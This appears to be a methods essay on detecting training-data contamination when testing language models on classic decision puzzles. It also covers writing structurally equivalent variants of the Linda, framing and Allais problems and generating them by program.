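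Yax and colleagues tested the method on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The test includes the bat-and-ball problem that Binz and Schulz gave to GPT-3. Yax and colleagues compared seven old puzzles with seven new ones that have the same structure. In the new version of the bat-and-ball problem, a scarf costs €210 more than a hat and the two cost €220 together, so the hat costs €5. They used Llama 7B, which Meta had trained before the new puzzles were published.

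The researchers then deliberately contaminated the model by training it further (fine-tuning it) on the new puzzles and their answers. A control model went through similar training without the puzzles. The last row of the table gives the Safe Score, a single number that replaces A and B in a later version of the paper. It is calculated from the area under the curve, and a value below 1 suggests contamination.

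| | Old puzzles, original model | New puzzles, original model | New puzzles, control model | New puzzles, model trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log A | −1.04 | 1.28 | 2.09 | −1.38 |
| log B | 3.38 | 0.37 | −0.43 | 3.50 |
| Safe Score | −0.40 | 2.64 | 2.98 | −0.83 |

The old puzzles have a low A and a high B, and so do the new ones once the model has trained on them. (The text of the first version describes the differences in A and B the wrong way round, but its figures and the later version agree on the direction.)

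The fine-tuning result is the more convincing of the two. The old and new puzzles differ in wording, so a sentence about a scarf and a hat might be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to memory. In the fine-tuning experiment, the text is the same for both models, so only the training can explain the change.

However, LogProber can easily miss light exposure. In the later version, Yax and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model on questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, with 100 copies of each test question. They varied the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. At a moderate rate, LogProber detected 95 percent of the questions the model had seen. At a tenth of that rate, it detected 13 percent, and only 1 percent on a set of programming problems. It never flagged a question that the model had not seen, so a positive result in these tests was good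 evidence of exposure. Because it missed so many questions at the lower rate, a negative result was only weak evidence that the model had not seen a question.

### Learning the answer without the question

Yax and colleagues found a more basic limitation when they varied which part of the puzzles the model learned to predict. Training on the questions alone gave a strong sign of contamination but did not improve the model's accuracy. When the model saw each question but learned to predict only the answer, it became very accurate, yet the probabilities it assigned to the questions showed no trace of the training.

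This matters because instruction tuning often works this way. If the tuning data contained the Linda problem with "bank teller" as the approved response, a model could learn that answer without LogProber detecting it. Yax and colleagues reply that the tuning data for open models is often public and small enough to search. That doesn't help with commercial models, whose tuning data is usually secret.

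LogProber also tests only the wording it is given. *Centaur* (2024), which presents a language model tuned on human choices from psychology experiments, applied the method to each experiment in its dataset. It treated a log B of 1 or more as possible contamination and found no evidence of contamination. This is some evidence that the base model had not memorized those prompts. But many of the experiments had already been published in journals, and a model could have been trained on their results without having seen these text versions of the instructions.

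### Detectors that need a whole dataset

Other methods test many items at once. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called CoDeC, which compares how well a model predicts an item with and without another item from the same dataset placed before it. The extra item usually improves the prediction when the dataset is unfamiliar, because it shows what kind of text is likely to follow. If the model has memorized the dataset, the extra item adds nothing new and tends to disrupt recall, so the prediction gets worse. The CoDeC score is the share of items whose prediction gets worse.

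Across thirteen models with known training data, the score ranked whole datasets correctly 99.9 percent of the time, placing one the model had trained on above one it had not. The method that only compares how well models predict the text did so about 76 percent of the time.

The test used by Zawalski and colleagues is a poor fit for a single vignette. With one item, the score can only be 0 or 100 percent, and they needed around 100 items for a stable estimate. The result might also depend on which problem is placed before the Linda problem, and it is unclear which to choose. The Bill problem comes from the same paper and has the same structure, while the Asian disease problem is also famous but otherwise has little in common with the Linda problem.

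Testing 100 classic vignettes together would not show whether a model had seen the Linda problem in particular. After Zawalski and colleagues trained a model on some MMLU questions, other MMLU questions that were not in its training data also scored as highly contaminated. They note that a high score doesn't prove that a dataset was in the training data, since closely related text can have the same effect. Scores for very mixed collections are also hard to interpret, because some are as high as 60 percent even when the model was not trained on the collection.

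### Asking the model

When researchers can see only the text of a model's replies, the simplest approach is a completion test. They give the model the beginning of a vignette and ask it to continue, or hide a word and ask it to fill the gap. An exact continuation of several sentences is hard to explain unless the model has memorized the text. Correctly filling in a single word is weaker evidence, especially if the word is easy to guess from context. In the description of Linda, "philosophy" is a better word to hide than "justice", because a woman like her could have studied many subjects, while "justice" often follows "social".

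A model can also work out some of the numbers in the other two problems by subtraction, so filling them in correctly does not show that it has seen the problems before. Given that 600 lives are at risk and Program A saves 200, it can calculate that 400 people die under Program C. In the first Allais choice, the 10% and 1% chances leave 89% for the remaining outcome.

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, ran the most systematic tests of this kind, although on questionnaires rather than choice problems. They tested 21 models on four questionnaires measuring personality, values, moral concerns and "dark" traits such as narcissism. In the first test, they gave a model a questionnaire's name and an item number and asked for the item's text. They scored the reply by its similarity in meaning to the real item, because a model might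 paraphrase. In the second, they hid the most informative word of an item, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved", and asked the model to supply it.

Three further tests measured knowledge of the scoring. Models had to say which trait an item measures, how many points each response earns, and which response would produce a requested score. The last column of the table lists the comparisons Han and colleagues suggest for the results.

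| Test | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Comparison value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the item from its number (similarity, higher is better) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32, from a short definition of the trait |
| Fill in the hidden word (share correct) | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.16 to 0.41, from low-scoring models |
| Match items to traits (accuracy score out of 1) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 for guessing on a five-trait questionnaire |
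| Give the points for each response (average error) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale |
| Reach a requested score (average error) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale |

Han and colleagues conclude that popular questionnaires are strongly contaminated. That seems right for GPT-5, which recovered about four in five of the hidden words. But the average model's attempts to write out an item were no closer to the real text than a generic definition of the trait would be. The near-perfect scores for matching items to traits add little evidence of contamination, because anyone who knows what extraversion means can see that being reserved is related to it. A model could also do well on the three scoring tests by understanding the items, without having memorized them.

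A low score on the first test isn't good evidence that a model is uncontaminated either. A model may have seen a questionnaire and still fail to recall a particular item, just as a psychologist who has used it for years might be unable to say what item 23 is. Han and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison values for the hidden-word test. No model is known to be uncontaminated, so they took the values from the model at the 10th percentile, which may also have seen the questionnaires.

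Another option is to ask the model which experiment a text comes from. *Machine Spirits* (2026) did this with the instructions for a laboratory experiment on asset prices, in which people forecast prices and bubbles form. OpenAI's o3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all correctly named the paper and its authors, but none could correctly report how high the bubbles had been, one of the study's main numerical results. The right answer was close to 1,000, and their answers were generally between 100 and 300.

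*Machine Spirits* also searched the reasons that models gave for their price forecasts for words that might reveal knowledge of the study. o3's reasons contained the most, including "laboratory", "previous experiments" and the name of Hommes, an economist known for this kind of experiment. This check has the advantage of not prompting the model to think about the source. A direct question about the source can affect later answers in the same conversation, so it belongs in a separate session.

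A model can correctly name an experiment without having seen the exact text of the question. A model asked where the question about Karl and his clocks comes from may well name the Linda problem, although the Karl question is new. That answer would reveal a paradigm script, but a researcher who wants to detect memorized wording has to include a few new vignettes for comparison. If the model names the Linda problem equally often for the old and new texts, its answers are no evidence about whether it has seen the original wording.

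A final method, CDD, which Yax and colleagues compared with LogProber, samples many answers to the same question and treats very similar answers as a sign of contamination. It flagged all of the MMLU questions, whether or not the model had seen them. It would presumably also flag the four models that always answered "bank teller" in Bini and colleagues' study, even though they could have given the same answers by applying the conjunction rule correctly every time.

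### From exposure to recall

A model that can recite the Linda problem and name its source may still have worked out its answer rather than recalled it. Yax and colleagues' model that was trained only on the questions learned the puzzles' wording but solved them no better than before, so exposure to a problem doesn't necessarily mean the model can recall its answer.

Some evidence from replicated experiments suggests that a model can recognize a study without matching its human results more closely. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 models with people on 258 experiments and also asked models to name the source paper from its materials. Recognition alone did not seem to affect how closely a model's responses matched the human data. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 12 classic studies for language models to take part in, and similarly found that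 a model's ability to name a study was not associated with how well it imitated the participants.

These results don't rule out an effect of memory on a particular problem. Recalling the typical human answer would bring a model closer to the human data, while recalling the textbook answer would take it further away, so the two effects could cancel out in an average over many studies. The three famous vignettes are also discussed more than most experiments in such a collection.

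A model's failure to recite a problem is just as hard to interpret. The model may have learned the answer during tuning without learning to predict the question, or been trained on a summary that didn't quote the vignette. It may also decline to reproduce published text. In any of these cases, it could still give the famous answer. To find out whether memory affects a model's choice, researchers have to compare its behavior on the original problem and on new versions with the same structure.

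## Rewriting a problem without changing its structure

A new version of the Linda problem can change a single comma or everything except the logic. How much a researcher should change depends on which kind of memory they want to keep the model from using. The table lists five changes, roughly from smallest to largest, that researchers can combine.

| Change | Example | What it disables | What can survive |
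|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Linda "speaks her mind" instead of being "outspoken" | Word-for-word continuation of the printed text | The name, the story and the answer attached to them |
| New names | Linda becomes Teresa | Recall triggered by a famous name | Recognition of the description |
| New numbers | 840 at stake instead of 600 | Recall triggered by 600, 200 and 1/3 | Recognition of the story |
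| New cover story | A frost in a tree nursery instead of an epidemic | Recognition of the topic | The paradigm script |
| New response format | Estimate each probability instead of choosing a statement | A remembered choice, such as "bank teller" | The paradigm script, perhaps in a weaker form |

Changing a problem's cover story, for example from patients to trees, makes the experiment harder to recognize but doesn't reliably remove the response pattern a model learned from the classic version. The model can apply that pattern just as easily to the new story.

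Small changes leave a model more likely to recall the original problem, but their effects are easier to interpret. If a model answers differently when Linda is renamed Teresa, the reason can't be that the new problem is harder, because nothing relevant has changed. A new cover story makes recall less likely but may also change how attractive the options are. A new response format changes what the experiment measures. For example, Tversky and Kahneman's students committed the conjunction fallacy much less often when they chose a statement to bet on than when they chose the more probable one. A model's answers in a new format therefore need to be compared with human answers in the same format.

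### A framing problem about apple trees

In a framing problem, N units are at stake. The sure option saves s of them, while the gamble saves all N with probability p and none otherwise. The two options save the same number on average if

$$s = pN.$$

Under the loss wording, the sure option loses N − s units, which equals (1 − p)N, the gamble's average loss.

A variant has to keep that equation and use the same introduction for both wordings. The sure option should mention only the units saved in one wording and only the units lost in the other, while the gamble gives both possible outcomes, as in the original. The setting, the kind of unit, N, p and the option labels may change, but N should be large enough for the outcomes to matter, and pN should be a whole number.

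With N = 840 and p = 1/4, the sure option saves 210 units or loses 630. For example:

> A hard frost will reach a tree nursery tonight. The nursery has 840 young apple trees, all of the same age and variety. Without protection, all of them will die. The owner has time to use only one of two methods.
>
> *Gain wording:* With Method 1, 210 trees will survive. With Method 2, there is a 1/4 probability that 840 trees will survive and a 3/4 probability that no trees will survive.
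>
> *Loss wording:* With Method 1, 630 trees will die. With Method 2, there is a 1/4 probability that no trees will die and a 3/4 probability that 840 trees will die.
>
> Which method would you choose?

Each person, or each separate session with a model, gets only one wording.

The trees are all of the same age and variety so that saving 210 of them saves a quarter of their total value. If the story were about 840 paintings in a flooded museum, a reader might assume that the staff would carry out the best 210 first. The sure option would then save more than a quarter of the collection's value, and a reader might prefer it for a reason unrelated to framing.

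In theory, the number at stake makes no difference, but the probability does. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, gives the formula from cumulative prospect theory, a later version of prospect theory, in which a gain of x units has the value x to the power 0.88. Leaving aside how people weight probabilities, the value of the sure gain divided by the value of the gamble is

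$$\frac{(pN)^{0.88}}{p\,N^{0.88}} = p^{-0.12}.$$

N cancels out of the ratio between the value of the sure option and that of the gamble. The sure gain is worth about 14 percent more than the gamble when p is 1/3, and about 18 percent more when p is 1/4. For losses, the ratio is (1 − p) to the power −0.12, so the sure loss feels about 5 percent worse than the gamble when p is 1/3 and about 3.5 percent worse when p is 1/4. Changing p from 1/3 to 1/4 should therefore make the sure option slightly more attractive in both wordings, but the change is too small to worry about. The full theory also gives small probabilities extra weight and predicts that the usual pattern reverses when p is low. Kühberger reports that a 1999 meta-analysis of human studies found no such reversal.

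### The "at least" objection

The two sure options are equivalent only if "210 trees will survive" means that exactly 210 will. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, argues that many people read such numbers as minimums. "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be saved, which leaves room for more survivors, and "400 people will die" can mean that at least 400 will die, which leaves room for more deaths. Someone who reads the options this way has a good reason to take the sure option in the first case and the gamble in the second.

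His main evidence comes from an experiment he published in 2014, which used a problem about 600 people at risk in a war-torn region. After choosing, 64 percent of the participants said they had read the number as "at least", 30 percent as "exactly" and 6 percent as "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who had read it as "at least".

In another of Mandel's experiments, adding the word "exactly" seemed to shrink the framing effect. In the original version, 58 percent chose the sure option under the gain wording and 26 percent under the loss wording. With "exactly", the figures were 59 and 43 percent. But each group had only about 38 people, so the margin of error on that 16-point difference is about 22 points. The result is compatible with no framing effect and also with the 32-point effect found in the original version. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the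 procedure with about 98 people per group and still found a strong framing effect. They also report that a colleague runs the experiment with "exactly" in his class every year. Over two years and 250 people, 63 percent chose the sure option under the gain wording and 25 percent under the loss wording.

Claus and Walch (2024), in *Numeral Modification and Framing Effects*, point out that Mandel asked people how they had interpreted the numbers immediately after they chose, so they may have picked the reading that justified their choice. In an earlier experiment, Claus put unrelated tasks between the choice and the interpretation question. There, 79 percent reported an exact reading, and the framing effect appeared both among them and among the rest. Claus and Walch then tested 52 students with the German word for "exactly" and again found a framing effect, with 51.9 percent choosing the sure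 option under the gain wording and 34.6 percent under the loss wording.

On this evidence, the "at least" reading is unlikely to explain the whole framing effect. But small changes in wording matter, and anyone who writes a variant can introduce them by accident. In another of Claus and Walch's experiments, "up to 200 people will be saved" and "up to 400 people will die" produced the usual effect, but replacing "up to" with "at most" reversed it.

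The information the options omit has an even larger effect. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested 1,697 American adults on four stories, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Different groups read different combinations of the good and bad halves of each option. The table illustrates four of the comparisons with numbers from the Asian disease problem.

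| Gain wording | Loss wording | Chose gamble, gain | Chose gamble, loss | Framing effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 saved, or 1/3 chance 600 saved and 2/3 chance none saved | 400 die, or 1/3 chance none die and 2/3 chance 600 die | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 |
| Same gamble, but "200 saved and 400 not saved" | Same gamble, but "200 do not die and 400 die" | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 |
| 200 saved, or 2/3 chance none saved | 400 die, or 1/3 chance none die | 11.3% | 82.3% | 71.0 |
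| 400 not saved, or 1/3 chance 600 saved | 200 do not die, or 2/3 chance 600 die | 62.0% | 20.7% | −41.3 |

The first row is the standard version. The second completes the description of the sure option, as a careful writer might easily do for clarity, and the effect in humans falls by more than half. Earlier studies, including Mandel's, mostly found no effect with complete descriptions. DeKay suggests that the earlier studies' small samples may be one reason for the difference.

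Adding a helpful explanation can alter the problem just as much. Jou, Shanteau and Harris (1996) gave people a reason for the numbers in the disease problem, which Mandel describes as a limit of 200 available vaccine doses, and the framing effect disappeared. When Mandel asked people how they read the numbers in that version, 71 percent took "200" to mean "at most 200". The nursery story would have the same problem if it mentioned that the owner had only 210 covers.

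The canonical version only partly describes the sure option and doesn't explain its number, so the variant should do the same. Adding "exactly" to both versions doesn't harm the comparison, but it changes the old problem's printed wording. It's probably best to leave the word out of the main comparison and add it to both problems in a second one. A researcher can also ask a model how it read the number, but Claus and Walch's concern applies here too, since the model might produce a reading to fit its earlier answer.

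### A conjunction problem about a restaurant

The Linda problem needs a description, a statement A that fits the description poorly, and a detail B that fits it well. Respondents compare A with "A and B". A must appear in the conjunction in the same words, and the description must make B more likely without actually stating it. Everything else may change, and the description doesn't even have to be about a person. For example:

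> A family runs a restaurant on the harbor wall of a small fishing town. Old nets and glass floats hang from the ceiling, and the owners write the menu on a slate each morning after the boats come in. Which is more probable?
>
> 1. The restaurant has a nightclub in its basement.
> 2. The restaurant has a nightclub in its basement and sells its own smoked fish.

The nightclub replaces the bank teller in the Linda problem, and the smoked fish replaces the feminist movement. The first statement is at least as probable as the second, but the second sounds more like the restaurant in the description. The problem should also be harder to recognize because it has no personality sketch or occupation.

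Suppose we replace the smoked fish with a fire extinguisher in the kitchen. Nearly every restaurant has one, so the detail is very probable, but nothing in the description points to it. Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013), in *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy*, separated these two properties in four studies and found that the fallacy depends on whether people see the description as supporting the added detail, rather than on how probable the detail is. The fire extinguisher should therefore attract few people. Because the fire-extinguisher question is less tempting, a model that answers it correctly and the smoked-fish question wrongly hasn't necessarily reasoned better in the first case or lost the help of memory in the second.

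A variant can depart from this structure without the writer noticing. *Meaningless is better* (Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr, 2024) used one that Suri and colleagues had written so that models could not rely on the published Linda problem. In it, a woman with long hair and a colorful coat sits reading in a café, and the respondent decides whether she is more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. The conjunction rule still applies, but the colorful coat makes "artist" a good fit, whereas "bank teller" is a poor fit for Linda. The story also nearly states the added detail, because the woman is already reading. Both options therefore suit the description and are almost equally probable. The variant is a reasonable conjunction problem but not a close counterpart to Linda.

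Chadimová and colleagues also tested versions in which meaningless codes replaced the words that might bias a model. "Artist" became "b321" and the coat became "a214s". They did this to reduce bias. The codes would also remove most of the cues for recall, but they remove the stereotype too. If a model makes fewer errors on the coded version, we can't tell whether it stopped recalling a memorized answer or was just no longer misled by the stereotype.

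In a variant with two options, readers may also take the shorter option to exclude the added detail, just as they may read "bank teller" in the original problem as "bank teller and not a feminist". This can change the right answer. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 restaurants like the one above have a nightclub in the basement, and 7 of those 10 sell their own smoked fish. Under the textbook reading, "has a nightclub" is true of 10 restaurants and "has a nightclub and sells its own smoked fish" is true of 7, so the first statement is more probable. If "has a nightclub" means "has a nightclub but doesn't sell its own smoked fish", it is true of only 3, and the second statement is more probable.

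Asking about each statement in a separate session avoids this reading. Another option is to add "whether or not it sells its own smoked fish" to the first statement. Tversky and Kahneman's students made fewer errors when the problem included such a phrase, either because it cleared up a misunderstanding or because it hinted at the answer. Either way, a variant with such a phrase should be compared only with a version of the Linda problem that also has one.

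### An Allais pair about delivery contracts

The Allais problem is harder to disguise, because its structure consists almost entirely of numbers. The first choice must be between a sure payment and a gamble that gives a large chance of the same payment, a smaller chance of a bigger one and a slight chance of nothing. The second choice must replace that large chance of the original payment with an equal chance of nothing in both options, and leave the rest alone. The amounts, probabilities and story can change.

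The table below uses a shared outcome with a probability of 80%, a sure payment of €400,000 and a larger payment of €1.2 million.

| Contract | 80% of cases | 18% of cases | 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | €400,000 | €400,000 | €400,000 |
| L | €400,000 | €1.2 million | nothing |
| V | nothing | €400,000 | €400,000 |
| W | nothing | €1.2 million | nothing |

To turn the table into a vignette, we add up the cases that pay the same amount:

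> You run a delivery business on your own and keep whatever it earns. You can accept one contract for next year, and the work is the same under each. If a contract's payment is uncertain, it depends on how much cargo arrives at the port, which you cannot influence.
>
> In the first choice, Contract K pays €400,000 for certain. Contract L has an 80% chance of paying €400,000, an 18% chance of paying €1.2 million and a 2% chance of paying nothing.
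>
> In the second choice, Contract V has a 20% chance of paying €400,000 and otherwise pays nothing. Contract W has an 18% chance of paying €1.2 million and otherwise pays nothing.

Someone who picks K and then W makes the same pair of choices that most people make in the original. The vignette shouldn't include the table, because it would make the shared outcome much easier to notice.

Comparing average payments is a quick way to catch mistakes. L pays €136,000 more than K on average, and W pays €136,000 more than V. If these differences had not been equal, the writer would have changed something other than the shared outcome. Equal differences don't prove that the pair is correct, so the table is still worth writing out.

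Even with the right numbers, the pair may not work. With these contracts, a person who follows expected utility theory plays safe both times only if €1.2 million is worth less than about 11% more to her than €400,000. If we shrink the amounts to €4 and €12, hardly anyone will feel that way or care much about certainty, and most people will probably gamble in both choices. The reversal would disappear even though the structure is intact. Kühberger describes a similar result for the framing effect in an experiment of his own. People showed the usual pattern with larger payoffs, but with small ones they took the risk under either wording.

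The opposite problem can arise when a story makes the safe option too attractive. If the delivery business had a loan to repay next year, even a 2% chance of earning nothing might be unacceptable. The algebra could still hold, because earning nothing would be equally bad in both choices, but some people would have a strong reason to choose the safe option, K.

Other stories do invalidate the algebra. Suppose the port offers Contract K as a favor and will be offended by a refusal. Turning down K would then harm the driver in a way that turning down V wouldn't, so a switch from K to W could be consistent with expected utility theory. The same amount of money has to have the same consequences in both choices. The driver also shouldn't be able to improve her chances by working harder, because then the stated probabilities would no longer be fixed.

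A business setting may also affect the answers. Managers often aim for the highest average profit, so a story about a large company might push respondents toward L and W. The example tries to avoid this by giving the money to a single driver, but only testing can show whether that works. In Binz and Schulz's experiment, after all, GPT-3 became more cautious when a program replaced a casino with investment funds.

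### Testing a variant on people

A variant that keeps the original problem's structure may still affect people differently. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of framing studies pooled more than 200 results from about 30,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. An updated analysis 20 years later, which corrected for unpublished studies, put the average at 0.52, with a range of 0.16 to 0.91 depending on the features of the task.

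Those features also included how the experiment manipulated risk and whether the same people saw both wordings, so the range overstates how much the cover story alone matters. Kühberger also describes a 2022 study by DeKay and colleagues that varied the story more directly. They used human lives, money, animals and crops, and multiplied the amounts by factors from 0.1 to 10. The framing effect averaged about 26 percentage points and persisted under almost all of these changes.

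The nursery problem will therefore probably produce some framing effect, but its size is hard to predict. The famous 50 points would be a poor guess, because across more than 40 studies with problems similar to the Asian disease problem, 63 percent of people chose the sure gain and 41 percent the sure loss, a framing effect of 22 points. If a model shows a 50-point effect on the original and a 22-point effect on a variant, it may have learned the published figures, but the variant might also produce a weaker effect in people. Researchers need human answers to the same variant to judge which explanation is more likely.

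There is even less evidence for the restaurant problem and the delivery contracts, since nobody has tested them on people. People may rarely commit the conjunction fallacy on the restaurant problem. If so, a model's correct answer to it would be little evidence of whether the model needed memory to get the Linda problem right.

A human trial should therefore include both the canonical version and the variant, with different people answering each. In framing problems, each wording should also go to different people. With 100 people per wording, a framing effect of about 22 points has a margin of error of about 14 points, which is small enough to show that an effect exists. But the difference between two such effects has a margin of about 19 points, which is too wide to show that the variant works as well as the original. With 400 people per wording, that margin falls to about 10 points.

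People can also know the famous problems. Claus and Walch excluded two participants who recognized that their experiment was about framing effects. It makes sense to ask participants at the end of a human trial whether they recognized the problem, and to report the results with and without those who did. Otherwise, the human comparison may have the same flaw as the model's answers.

### Variants written by language models

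A language model can write a hundred new cover stories in a few minutes, but they may stay too close to the original. Researchers' own versions often do too. Kühberger remarks that "600 seems to be a magical number", because most studies use it, usually with the original probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. A model trained on those studies has probably learned to reuse these numbers. If someone asks it for a new Asian disease problem, it may well move the epidemic to a space station but leave 600 colonists at risk. Its new version of the Linda problem might describe a single woman with strong political opinions and a dull job.

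A model might also make the problem too clear, for example by adding that the other 630 trees will die or explaining that the nursery has only 210 covers. Either change looks like an improvement, but the results of DeKay and of Jou and colleagues suggest that it would weaken or remove the effect seen in people.

Both risks are smaller if the model writes only the setting. A researcher can ask the model for a situation in which someone must protect many identical objects, without mentioning framing or any experiment, and then write the options by hand. It's also better to use a different model from the one under test. A model tends to write text to which it assigns high probability, so its variants may stay close to text it has memorized.

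### Checking that two versions are equivalent

The following checks cover the arithmetic, the wording and the way readers understand a variant:

1. Work out the textbook answer from the variant alone, without looking at the original. If it is different or unclear, the structure has changed.
2. Recalculate every number. In a framing problem, check that s = pN and that the sure gain and the sure loss add up to N. In an Allais pair, write out the table of cases and confirm that only the shared outcome differs between the two choices.
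3. Put the old and new versions side by side and mark what each leaves unsaid. Look for an added "exactly", "at most" or "only", a missing half that the variant has filled in, or a reason for a number that the original does not explain.
4. For a conjunction problem, ask a few people which of the two parts fits the description. They should pick the added detail and not the basic statement.
5. Ask someone who doesn't know the experiment to explain their choice. If they mention a loan, an angry customer or the best paintings, remove that part of the story.
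6. Keep the response format and the order of the options the same, or vary them in the same way for both versions.
7. In a separate session, ask the model under test which experiment the variant comes from. If it names the original, it could be using the paradigm script.
8. Run both versions on people, and settle on the final wording before any model sees it. Otherwise, it's tempting to keep the variants that give the expected result.

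## Generating choice problems by program

A careful writer might produce ten good variants by hand, which is enough to show that a model behaves differently on new problems but not enough to tell a general tendency from the quirks of a few plots. Procedural generation uses a program to produce many problems by drawing numbers and story elements under stated constraints. People still write the stories and choose the constraints, and the program combines them and does the arithmetic.

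### A generator for Allais pairs

The program starts from a structure, here the common-consequence pair. The pair's parameters are a smaller payment x, a larger payment y, the probability c of the shared outcome and the probability p of the larger payment.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | x for certain | y with probability p, x with probability c, otherwise nothing |
| Choice 2 | x with probability 1 − c, otherwise nothing | y with probability p, otherwise nothing |

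In the canonical version, c is 0.89 and p is 0.10. If the program draws c = 0.76 and p = 0.20, with payments of €350,000 and €900,000, Option B in the first choice has a 4% chance of paying nothing. The second choice is between a 24% chance of €350,000 and a 20% chance of €900,000.

For the pair to be valid, the larger payment must exceed the smaller one, and c + p must be below 1. Otherwise B could never pay less than A, so nobody would have a reason to choose A.

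Other constraints keep the choice difficult. With utility scaled so that u(0) = 0 and u(x) = 1, expected utility theory requires A in both choices if

$$u(y) < \frac{1-c}{p},$$

and B in both if u(y) is larger than that. The right-hand side is 1.1 in the canonical version and 1.2 in the new one. If c were 0.50 and p were 0.10, it would be 5, so anyone who thinks €900,000 is less than five times as good as €350,000 should play safe both times. The algebra would still hold, but hardly anyone would switch.

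Unconstrained draws mostly produce pairs of that kind. If a program picks the three probabilities in the first gamble at random, fewer than 2 percent of the pairs will have a c of at least 0.70 and a right-hand side of at most 1.25. These limits are only a rough guess at where people switch, so they need to be tested on people. It's more efficient to draw c and the small chance of nothing, then find p by subtraction.

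Next, the program fills the gaps in a story template, such as the one about delivery contracts. The second choice is the matched control for the first, so the program fills each gap once and copies the result into both texts.

To check the mathematics, the program subtracts each payment's probability under B from its probability under A. In the example, this gives +24 percentage points for €350,000, −20 for €900,000 and −4 for nothing, in both choices. If the differences match, expected utility theory gives A the same advantage in both choices, whatever the utilities are. The program should read the numbers from the finished text, because a template can print the wrong number even when the calculation was right.

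The program also rejects duplicates and near-copies of published numbers. Finally, it records the seed, the starting number for the computer's random number generator, so that the same program can produce the same problems again. If a language model writes part of the text, the seed may not be enough to reproduce it, so the researcher has to save the text as well.

In pseudocode, with probabilities in whole percentages to avoid rounding errors:

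```
function make_pair(rng, stories, published, used):
    repeat:
        c = rng: whole number from 70 to 90    # shared outcome
        s = rng: whole number from 1 to 4      # nothing, in choice 1
        p = 100 - c - s                        # larger payment
        x = rng: multiple of 10,000 from 200,000 to 600,000
        y = rng: multiple of 10,000 from 2x to 4x
        story = rng: one of stories

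        if (100 - c) / p > 1.25: draw again
        if c and p are both within 2 of a published pair: draw again
        if (c, p, y/x, story) is in used: draw again

        choice_1 = A: {x: 100}
                   B: {y: p, x: c, 0: s}
        choice_2 = A: {x: 100 - c, 0: c}
                   B: {y: p, 0: 100 - p}

        details = fill the gaps in story once
        text_1 = write(story, details, choice_1, rng: option order)
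        text_2 = write(story, details, choice_2, rng: option order)

        read all payments and probabilities back from both texts
        for each payment z in {0, x, y}:
            if A1[z] - B1[z] is not equal to A2[z] - B2[z]:
                stop and report an error

        add (c, p, y/x, story) to used
        return text_1, text_2, and all the values drawn

rng = random number generator started from seed
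make as many pairs as needed
save the pairs, the seed and the version of the program
```

The program shuffles the options in each choice separately because models often favor an option because of its position. A model that always picks the first option will then switch in the Allais direction about as often as in the opposite direction, so the two kinds of switch will roughly cancel out.

If the list of published pairs contains only the canonical one and Kahneman and Tversky's pair with payments of 2,400 and 2,500, the program can produce only 61 combinations of probabilities. Most of the variety has to come from the amounts and the stories, and generating a thousand problems from five stories does not increase the number of stories tested.

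### Generators that researchers have built

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that generates tests for 30 cognitive biases. Each test has a control template and a nearly identical treatment template. In the test for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, both templates describe a manager who must allocate a resource, and both ask what percentage to allocate. The treatment template first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than, say, 87%.

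GPT-4o filled most of the gaps with text suited to one of 200 business scenarios, and a random draw supplied values such as 87. Each combination of bias and scenario has five tests, for a total of 30,000. The tests cover framing but not the conjunction fallacy or the Allais problem.

Malberg and colleagues read 300 of the tests and found 3 with flaws that could affect the logic. If that sample is typical, about 300 of the 30,000 are flawed. But they read only ten tests per bias, so a template that produced a flawed test one time in ten would have had a 35 percent chance of showing no flaw. For seven biases, a program also checked whether the inserted text followed strict rules, such as containing no numbers. The text passed every time for four of these biases and between 96.7 and 99.6 percent of the time for the other three.

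The scoring rule needs checking too. The score is usually the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. A model that moves from 0% to 10% therefore gets the maximum score of 1, while one that moves from 50% to 100% gets only 0.5.

People can also write the scenarios themselves and use a program only to vary them. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, did this with 220 scenarios on eight biases and collected over 2.8 million responses from 45 models, or more than 280 per model for the average scenario. With that many responses, researchers can measure precisely how a model responds to those scenarios, but they learn much less about how it would respond to others.

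Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, built a benchmark from four existing sets of tests. Every item comes in two versions, one with a trigger for a bias and one without. They say every task has a correct answer that a program can compute, but this isn't true of the judgment items. Those are Malberg and colleagues' tests, where an answer counts as accurate if it matches the model's own answer without the trigger. When an item asks for a percentage of a marketing budget, for example, no answer is correct, so the score measures consistency. Consistency is reasonable to measure, but a model that always answered 50% would get full marks.

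Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether the model was reading a biased prompt or a control. The classifier was right more than 99 percent of the time, but it had learned to detect an extra instruction in the controls to think carefully. They rewrote the prompts so that both versions had the same structure and differed only in whether they encouraged or discouraged the bias. A generator can create the same problem if one of its two templates is longer or more explicit than the other.

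Their results also show that the order of the options matters. On opinion questions, the three models they tested picked the first option 77 to 79 percent of the time, compared with about 37 percent expected by chance.

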